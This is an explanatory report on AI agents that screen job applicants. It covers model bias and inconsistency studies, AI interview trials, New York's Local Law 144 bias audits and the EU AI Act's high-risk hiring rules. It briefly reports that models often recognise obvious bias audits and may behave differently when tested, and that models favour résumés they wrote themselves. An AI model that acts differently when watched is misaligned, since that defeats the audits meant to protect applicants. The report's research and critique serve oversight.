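A language model can give different answers to the same question, because most systems include randomness when they generate text. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumé scores from three runs of each model, using a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement. Three models reached at least 0.90 and most fell between 0.75 and 0.90, but a few did poorly. In several cases the ranking of résumés varied less than the scores, so the inconsistency would matter less to an employer that takes the top 400 than to one that uses a fixed cutoff score.

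Many results can change between runs even when the figure is high. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a study of marking students' answers, DeepSeek reached 0.992 on a similar statistic for scores averaged over several runs, but two runs gave exactly the same score only 72% of the time. The retailer should therefore ask how many applicants moved across the cutoff between runs. If 5% of 2,000 applicants did, 100 people's chances of an interview depended on which run the retailer used. Averaging several runs would reduce that number, and a recruiter could read the borderline files.

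Agreement between an agent's runs does not show that it is accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. It also does not show that another model would reach the same judgments. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three OpenAI models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés.

### Résumés written by AI

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, and the employer's agent may run on the same model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had seven models write their own versions. When the models judged both, most strongly favoured their own versions over the originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality. On the researchers' measure, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

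In their simulation of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If the retailer shortlisted 20 of every 100 applicants who wrote their own résumés, it would shortlist about 25 to 32 of every 100 equally qualified applicants who used its model. Sales was among the worst-affected fields, which should concern a retailer.

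Models favoured their own text less consistently over other models' text than over human writing. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own text to text from Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own text over other models'. Xu and colleagues cut the bias against human writing by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or by letting several models vote. These models are no longer current, so the size of the effect may have changed. An ordinary correspondence test won't reveal this bias, because both résumés in a matched pair have the same author. The vendor needs a separate test that compares human-written and AI-written résumés for the same career.

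### Trials of AI interviews

The experiments so far all concern written applications. The best evidence on interviews comes from the large field trial in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which covered customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by humans. The AI's interviewees were also 17% more likely to be hired and still employed a month later. Among people who had accepted an offer, the retention gain was only 6%, so most of the 17% reflects the larger number of offers.

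Those extra offers do not seem to have gone to weaker workers, since Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in their revised paper that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. The most likely explanation for the gains is that the AI covered more topics and interviewed more consistently. In a survey, applicants also reported gender discrimination less often with the AI (3.30% versus 5.98%).

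About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. The recruitment firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the trial ended.

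The trial was large and used random assignment, so it is strong evidence that a voice agent can gather information at least as well as recruiters. But it did not test an agent that also scores the answers and rejects people, as the retailer's does.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing an AI's assessments. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether a recruiter would see the AI's report or only the résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager who didn't know which group the candidates were in then interviewed those who were shortlisted. The pass rate was 46% with the report and 29% without it. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants, found a similar gap of 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the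 gap could be due to chance. The outcome measured was success in another interview, not job performance. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

About 75% of the people invited to that 30-to-40-minute interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues also describe a randomised study by Avery and colleagues (2026) of roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the drop was concentrated among women and the best-qualified applicants. A bias test on completed interviews would not detect this drop, so the retailer should compare how many people in each group start the interview and how many finish it.

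### Why the studies disagree

Keita and colleagues found that models favoured men, the opposite of Gao and colleagues' result for recent models. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and ethnic group, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. The men's versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The models' age can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because both included a DeepSeek model, though perhaps not the same version.

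The two teams asked different questions, and a model may invite more women to interview while suggesting lower pay for them. Their résumés also differed. Gao and colleagues changed only names, whereas Keita and colleagues also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". Much of the gap came from these adjectives. When Keita and colleagues used the same wording for men and women on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role.

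Some published differences may be due to chance. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. They planned 36 comparisons in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about two of these look significant on average (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). After correcting for this, they found no significant differences. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured, which helps to explain why studies that rank candidates can disagree with studies that score them one at a time.

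These experiments suggest that recent models have small, unstable biases in response to names. In decisions about whom to interview, these biases favour women and Black applicants more often than they harm them. That is a reasonable starting assumption for a new agent, but it is too imprecise to replace a test.

### Why a fair result may not carry over

Karvonen and Marks began with simple tests in which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. Removing names didn't remove the bias, because models also reacted to colleges with mostly Black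 or mostly white students.

Karvonen and Marks brought the gaps below 2.5% by editing the model's internal representations of race and gender. An employer that rents its agent from a vendor usually can't make these edits itself, but it can ask whether the vendor has made them.

The wording of the job advert can also change the result of a bias test. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. A vendor's test with neutral adverts may therefore reveal little about how the agent will treat candidates when a retailer's advert asks for people who will "fit in with our shop family".

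Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit as one. A test built from ordinary applications, with the employer's usual instructions, is harder to recognise.

So the retailer would do best to test the agent on last year's 2,000 applications, using its own adverts, instructions and cutoff. Running two versions of each application, with different names, three times each takes 12,000 runs. These cover both the correspondence test and the repeat-run test, and are enough to detect a difference of about two points. The retailer can then vary addresses, colleges and employment gaps on a smaller set of applications.

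### The comparison with human recruiters

An agent that does badly on these tests may still be better than the process it replaces. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and little change over time. In one US experiment, researchers sent employers about 83,000 applications, and those with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a reply.

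*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) quotes a research summary that reports larger gaps. For every 100 positive responses that comparable applicants received, Black applicants received about 68 and disabled applicants 59. Women received 104 for every 100 that men received.

Recent models probably penalise Black names less than human employers do, and some favour them. The comparison is rough, because a two-percentage-point gap matters more when employers call back 7% of applicants than when a model accepts half. The evidence on disability is less reassuring. In an experiment by Glazko and colleagues (2024), mentioned by Keita and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards.

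Recruiters' expectations are a poor guide to whether AI or human interviews are better. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the recruiters surveyed for the voice interview trial expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own. Jabarian thinks the technology currently best suits high-volume, structured roles, which would include most shop jobs.

The main argument for holding software to a higher standard is scale. A biased recruiter affects the people whose files she reads, but a popular model can repeat the same bias at thousands of employers, leaving a rejected applicant with fewer places to try. But software is also much easier to test, because a recruiter can't judge 24,024 matched pairs or forget the first version in a pair before reading the second.

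The retailer can still make a rough comparison by giving its recruiters a few hundred of the test files, with each recruiter seeing only one version of any application. A sample that size would reveal only large gaps, but without it the retailer would be comparing its agent with perfection rather than with its recruiters.

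## Carrying out and reading New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside auditor to count how often a tool advances people of each sex and race, and the employer to publish the figures. This is simpler than sending an agent matched applications or running the same application twice, neither of which the city requires. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

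### What the employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) gives an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) three main duties:

- get a bias audit from an independent auditor no more than a year before using the tool;
- publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it began using the tool;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

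The employer must also disclose what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The duties cover jobs based at least partly in the city and remote jobs attached to a city office, but only if recruiters rely on the tool's output heavily enough for the tool to count as an AEDT. These duties fall on the employer, and the vendor does not have to audit its own product, though it can commission an audit for its customers to use.

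An employer must give ten business days' notice before using the tool, but one general notice on its careers page is enough, even for jobs it advertises later. If the retailer posted its notice in January, its agent could reject someone in June within minutes of her applying. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation. The city's rule explicitly doesn't require employers to offer an alternative process, though DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out".

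The New York City Administrative Code sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is a failure to notify a candidate. If the retailer used an unaudited agent every day for a year, the penalties for the missing audit alone could reach

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500.

The law sets no pass mark. According to the City of New York's FAQ, the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results. The retailer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 for women and go on using the agent. It would still risk a claim under anti-discrimination law, which a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

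The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It could therefore show no bias even if an agent rejected every applicant over 50.

### How the auditor does the work

The employer or vendor first chooses an auditor, since the city keeps no list of approved ones. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in either company.

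The auditor then normally uses historical data, which means records of how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers can pool their records. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and the other employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

If there are too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor can use test data, which means any data that is not historical. The city has not defined that phrase or set standards for test data. The published summary only has to include the reason for using test data and its source.

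There are three formulas:

selection rate = people in the group whom the tool advances ÷ people in the group who applied

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group whom the tool scored

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group that did best

Auditors calculate a selection rate for tools that advance or classify people, and a scoring rate for tools that score them. An agent that does both seems to need both calculations. But if a recruiter applies the score cutoff herself, the vendor can argue that its agent only scores people.

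The auditor calculates the figures for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, a total of 23 ratios. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its ratio but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and rate. The employer then publishes the counts, rates and ratios, and keeps them online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

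### The retailer's audit

Suppose all 2,000 of the retailer's applicants want jobs in its New York shops. The part of the audit that deals with sex looks like this:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Women | 900 | 162 | 18% | 0.82 |
| Unknown | 100 | (18, not published) | | |

The women's ratio is 0.18 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.82, which narrowly passes the four-fifths rule. If the agent had advanced four fewer women, the ratio would have dropped below 0.80.

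The four-fifths rule takes no account of how many people applied, so it can't show whether a gap is likely to be chance. A significance test can. The usual one divides the gap between the two rates by the amount that the gap would typically vary by luck:

z = (0.22 − 0.18) ÷ √(0.201 × 0.799 × (1/1,000 + 1/900)) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.201 is the selection rate for men and women together (382 of 1,900), and 0.799 is the share not selected. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant when z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The probability for a gap as large as the retailer's is about 3%. If the agent had advanced men and women at the same rate, about 181 women would have advanced, 19 more than the actual number.

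So the retailer passes one common check and fails the other. The two checks agree in one of the worked examples that come with the city's rule and disagree in the other. In the first, a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit", and the women's ratio is again 0.82. With so few people, z is only about 1.2, and the gap could easily be due to chance. In the second, a résumé screener advances 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of 0.84 passes the ratio check, but z is about 2.6, so the evidence of a real difference is stronger than in the retailer's case.

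Small groups cause the opposite problem, because a single decision can change the ratio substantially. In the résumé example, the tool advances seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. A reader who saw only the ratios might worry about this group and not about the Black applicants.

The rule doesn't require auditors to test for statistical significance. Anyone can run the test if the published summary includes the counts, which makes the counts more useful than the ratios. In an audit with 23 ratios, a few gaps may look significant by chance, so a single bad result for a small group is worth checking against next year's data before drawing a conclusion.

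Neither check shows what caused a gap. Unlike a correspondence test, a bias audit compares real applicants, who differ in experience and availability as well as sex. If more of the men could work weekends, the agent might be applying a legitimate requirement. The retailer would have to find out which criterion put women at a disadvantage and whether it predicts performance in the job.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

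The audit leaves out the 100 applicants who didn't give their sex. The city forbids auditors to guess it from a name or have software infer it. That keeps wrong guesses out of the figures, but it also lets auditors exclude any number of such applicants, provided they report how many.

The retailer knows that its agent advanced 18 of the 100 and rejected 82. The table shows how much the women's impact ratio could change depending on how many in each group were women.

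| Which of the 100 are women | Ratio if the others stay out of the count | Ratio if the others are men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| All 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Only the 82 rejected | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Only the 18 advanced | 0.89 | 0.96 |

If all 100 unknowns are women, the ratio stays the same, because 18% of them advanced, the same rate as for the other women. The ratio changes if the women among the unknowns advanced at a higher or lower rate than the known women. The extremes are unlikely, but the retailer was only four women away from failing the four-fifths rule, so even a mild imbalance among the unknowns could bring the ratio below 0.8.

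An outsider knows less than the retailer, because the published summary doesn't have to include how many of the unknowns advanced. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, dealt with this by assuming that everyone unknown belongs to one group and that either none or all of them advanced. For a group with *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* unknowns in the audit, the selection rate must then lie between

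s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

For the retailer's women, that is between 162 ÷ 1,000 and 262 ÷ 1,000, or 16.2% to 26.2%. Dividing by the men's 22% gives a ratio from 0.74 to 1.19. A reader couldn't tell from the published figures alone whether the agent disadvantaged or favoured women. Publishing the 18 as well would narrow the range considerably.

### The trouble with the median

For tools that score people, the city first proposed comparing each group's average score. After public comments, it switched to comparing the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this tests for bias at only one cutoff, the one that would advance half the applicants, although an employer may use a very different one.

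The retailer's agent advances the top 20% of candidates. If exactly half the men and half the women score above the median, their scoring rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.00. But if men are overrepresented near the top, the same scores can produce the 0.82 at the retailer's cutoff. A vendor that described its agent as a scoring tool could publish the 1.00.

In Filippi and colleagues' first example, two groups both have an average and median score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, about 24% of the more spread-out group score above 60, compared with 5% of the other. The impact ratio at that cutoff is 0.2, while the city's measure is still 1.00.

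Real scores are less extreme. Filippi and colleagues checked ten scoring models from a recruitment company for bias by sex and by ethnicity, using data on 77,460 candidates. The company advanced people who scored at least 50 out of 100. In 16 of the 20 checks, the median and the company's real cutoff gave the same result under the four-fifths rule. In three of the other four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cutoff but not at the median. The median's error rate is worth fixing, and it would probably be higher for an employer that advances only a small fraction of applicants.

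Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cutoff, and the other measures the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would suit a vendor whose customers use different cutoffs. An employer that knows its own cutoff can more simply calculate the ratio there. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, but their objection is a matter of arithmetic, so their employer doesn't affect whether it is correct.

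### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to collect every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city has no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports, posted by only 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

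The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, but much of that software isn't an AEDT, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure lawbreaking. The law covers promotion as well as hiring, but none of the audits dealt only with promotion. If the retailer used its agent's staff ratings to choose supervisors in New York, it would have no published example to follow.

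**The ratios.** In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That sounds alarming beside the figure from an earlier search by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. But the two are compatible, because each audit contains so many ratios. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and an audit reports 20 of them, the chance that at least one is below is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

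The 53% is therefore roughly what one would expect if low ratios were uncommon and scattered across audits, although this assumes the ratios are independent, which is not quite true. Many of the low ratios may come from small groups. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

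More than half of the audits (54%) had a ratio above 1. This should be impossible, since the rule divides every group's rate by the highest one. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark, often after excluding a small group that had the highest rate. Two employers' ratios are therefore comparable only if their auditors chose the benchmark in the same way.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues' formula showed that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which they consider unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are good evidence that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to clear a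 tool of bias, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. Some of the test data was useless for detecting bias. One audit used a random number generator to score made-up applicants. Random scores average out the same for every group, so the ratios would be near 1 however the real tool behaved. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

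Pooled historical data at least describes real people, but they may be another company's applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on the video-interview vendor HireVue that appeared to share some results. An airline, a bank, a drug company and a clothing chain probably don't attract the same applicants or set the same cutoffs. The rule allows this sharing, and in most cases a reader couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

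The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. In 62%, the researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for. Without a version number, they also couldn't tell whether a change between two years' results came from the tool or from the applicants. This is a particular problem for agents because their underlying models change. The rule has no provision on when an updated tool needs a new audit.

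The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, or posted a new audit that the researchers missed. Some successors analysed data from the same period as the year before, so the second audit nearly repeated the first. Companies tended to post the new audit at the old web address, erasing the earlier results.

Companies often drew far stronger conclusions than their audits supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version seemed to omit the number of applicants in each group. One auditor graded tools as having "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit by that firm that recorded a failure. A sensible reader would skip the verdict and look for the number of applicants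 in each group, the number whose demographics are unknown, the source of the data and the cutoff.

### How the city enforced the law up to 2025

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the city council that it had not received many (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law when the law passed, and took an "education-first approach".

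Six months later, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review helps explain the lack of complaints. The comptroller's staff called 311, the city's hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misdirected and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

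The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. No tribunal had tested the comptroller's findings, but the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help, so its count is less reliable.

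All 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had already found to have published an audit. The department was checking the paperwork of employers that had done at least some of what the law required, and it had no method for finding those that had done nothing.

In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it had barely looked for any. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking and demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller's staff had identified. Timko and Schmidt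 work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

### What changed in 2026

Samuel Levine became the department's commissioner in January 2026. He had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. His first targets were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

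By November, algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. The mayor has also given the department more money and staff. Its new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers (Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*). That case shows the department can pursue a large company over an algorithm-driven business when it knows whom to investigate and has the records. But it has no list of employers that use AEDTs and no routine way to get one.

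The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported around the time of an October council hearing that Levine's wider AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 would be an obvious place to start, but searches of public sources found no fine under it through November 2026. The city may have issued penalties without publicity, and the comptroller's review described enforcement actions as rare rather than nonexistent. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation was still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk.

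The rules do not appear to have changed either. In August 2026, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the law still had a link to the original rule and a statement that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. People can, however, file a complaint through the page without creating an account or calling the hotline.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect the city's own employees, both in hiring and in their daily work. The study won't cover private employers such as the retailer. The department's report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for completing the study. It is unclear whether the work has started.

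### The case for disclosure

Supporters of the law can fairly reply that it was never meant to certify tools as unbiased. It never required companies to prove their software wasn't racist or sexist, though early news coverage cited by Gerchick and colleagues told readers it would. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law's purpose as making employers account publicly for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

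An audit based on an employer's own historical data has some value because, unlike a laboratory test, it shows what happened to real applicants under the combined effects of the job advert, the cutoff and the vendor's settings.

Employers have also published unflattering results. Half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8, so disclosure isn't purely public relations. Rejected applicants' lawyers, the Commission on Human Rights and companies choosing between vendors can all read those figures. Researchers could criticise the audits in such detail only because the law had made them public.

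There are reasons not to set a pass mark. A legal minimum of 0.8 would fail the retailer for advancing four fewer women. In the city's résumé example, it would flag the result for 17 Native American women but not the significant gap for Black applicants. It would also give employers another reason to decide that their tool isn't an AEDT, or to pool their data with that of companies whose numbers look better.

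The defence is much weaker in practice, because it depends on employers publishing their audits. Only 31 organisations posted audits in 16 months, so most applicants in New York had nothing to read, and those who did might have been reading random numbers. A pass mark wouldn't solve that. Gerchick and colleagues propose more useful changes. Employers would file each audit with the city before using a tool, and the city would keep all of them in one public place, in a standard format, with old versions preserved. Audits would also have to include results for people whose demographic data is missing, and measures that reflect the cutoffs employers actually use.

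Most of this would need a new law or rule, but the department could use its existing powers to act on the 17 potential violations the comptroller identified.

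## Meeting the EU's rules for high-risk employment systems

The EU AI Act regulates how a vendor builds a hiring agent and how an employer uses it, whereas New York's law requires an employer to publish a set of ratios. The retailer's agent is on the Act's high-risk list because it scores applicants, so both the vendor and the retailer will have duties. Most of those duties won't apply until 2 December 2027, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026.

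### The timetable

The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. These are the dates that matter to an employer:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work; duty to support staff's AI literacy, in a stricter version than today's |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
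| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 (newer ones had to comply at once) |
| 2 December 2027 | Vendors' and employers' duties for high-risk employment systems |

The 2027 date comes with an exemption that could matter more than the delay. If a system was on the EU market before then, the high-risk rules apply only after its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model, so the retailer could buy the agent in 2029 and still be outside the rules if the vendor had launched it before the 2027 date and had not significantly changed the design. The exemption covers "operators", which includes employers. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

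Few agents stay the same for long. Replacing the underlying language model looks like a "significant change", but the Act doesn't define the phrase. A vendor that wants to retain the exemption therefore has a reason to keep using an old model even when a newer one would treat applicants more fairly.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied. For employers, the most important is the ban in Article 5(1)(f) on using AI to infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The only exceptions are medical and safety reasons, and a shop could hardly claim either for a job interview.

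The AI Act plainly bans the retailer from using its voice interviewer to rate the enthusiasm of staff at the till. It probably also bans marking applicants down for sounding bored, because "the areas of workplace" seems wide enough to include hiring. Software that looks for enthusiasm in a written answer is probably outside the ban. The definition of emotion recognition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face.

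The retailer should ask its vendor now what each feature measures, since one called an "engagement score" may measure tone of voice. The Act also bans software that uses biometric data to work out someone's race or trade union membership.

### What the vendor must do

Article 16 lists the provider's duties, which here fall on the vendor. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text. Together with the technical requirements it refers to, the list comes to this:

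| Duty | For the vendor of the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for ways the agent could harm applicants, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and keep looking after launch |
| Data quality | Use data that represent the people and places the agent will deal with, and examine the data for bias |
| Documentation | Record how the agent works and how it meets the requirements |
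| Logging | Make the agent record its activity automatically |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that a person can understand, override and stop it |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |
| Conformity assessment | Check the agent against the requirements before selling it, then sign a declaration and add the CE mark |
| Registration | Enter the agent in the EU's database |
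| Monitoring after sale | Collect evidence of how the agent performs and correct problems |

The rules on risk management are the most specific about testing. Before launch, the vendor must test the agent against measures and thresholds set in advance. That should stop the vendor from running ten bias tests and reporting only the one that came out well. The vendor must also consider whether the agent is likely to harm people under 18, which is relevant to a shop that hires 16-year-olds. But the vendor chooses the thresholds, and the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", a judgment that in practice the vendor makes first.

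No one outside the vendor has to check an AI agent for employment decisions before it is sold. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that providers of employment systems follow a procedure based on "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* says the vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the EU AI Act's rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies its design process and monitoring plans. A regulator can later demand proof that the agent complies.

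Self-assessment is a weakness because the vendor wants to sell the product. An outside assessor might not do better. New York requires independent auditors, and one of them gave made-up applicants random scores. The Commission can extend outside assessment to employment systems without a new law, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

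The vendor must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing an agent's language model may not count if the vendor's original documents describe how it will replace the model and retest the agent each time. If the documents don't cover this and the new model scores people differently, the replacement probably does count. Vendors will be tempted to describe many possible changes in advance to avoid repeating the assessment. Even so, the EU rule goes further than New York's law, which has no equivalent.

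### The missing standards

The Act requires appropriate accuracy and sufficiently representative data, and leaves the detail to technical standards written by European standards bodies. A vendor that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without standards, a vendor has to decide for itself whether an agent that picks the better of two candidates 85% of the time is accurate enough.

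The standards are late. The European Union acknowledged the delay in the preamble to its July 2026 law and told the Commission to have support ready "in due time".

Official guidance is late as well. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due on 2 February 2026. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that a draft was open for comment until 23 June, with no clear date for a final version. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided between companies in the supply chain. Guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before vendors need it.

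When standards are lacking, providers of some biometric systems must bring in an outside assessor, but vendors of employment systems still assess their own compliance and may end up doing so without agreed criteria.

### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties. From December 2027, the retailer would have to:

- use the agent according to the vendor's instructions;
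- assign people to oversee it who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use when a risk appears;
- keep the agent's logs;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the agent at work, and tell applicants that they are subject to it;
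- cooperate with regulators.

The first duty gives the vendor's instructions legal force. If they require a recruiter to read every file near the cutoff, the retailer breaks the law by letting the agent reject those applicants without that review. The retailer has much more freedom if the instructions don't include such a requirement. An employer should therefore read the instructions before signing the contract, because following them may take more recruiters than it has.

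The Act requires overseers to have the authority and training to do more than click "approve". A store manager who can't reinstate a rejected applicant doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a recruiter who can reinstate people but has never learned how the agent goes wrong. The Act does not specify how many files one person can oversee, and employers are free to organise the work.

The employer's duty over input data applies only to the data it controls. For the retailer, that means the job requirements it enters and any past records it uploads. If it uploads the files of its best sales staff as examples, and nearly all of those staff are men under 30, it will have trouble arguing that the data is representative.

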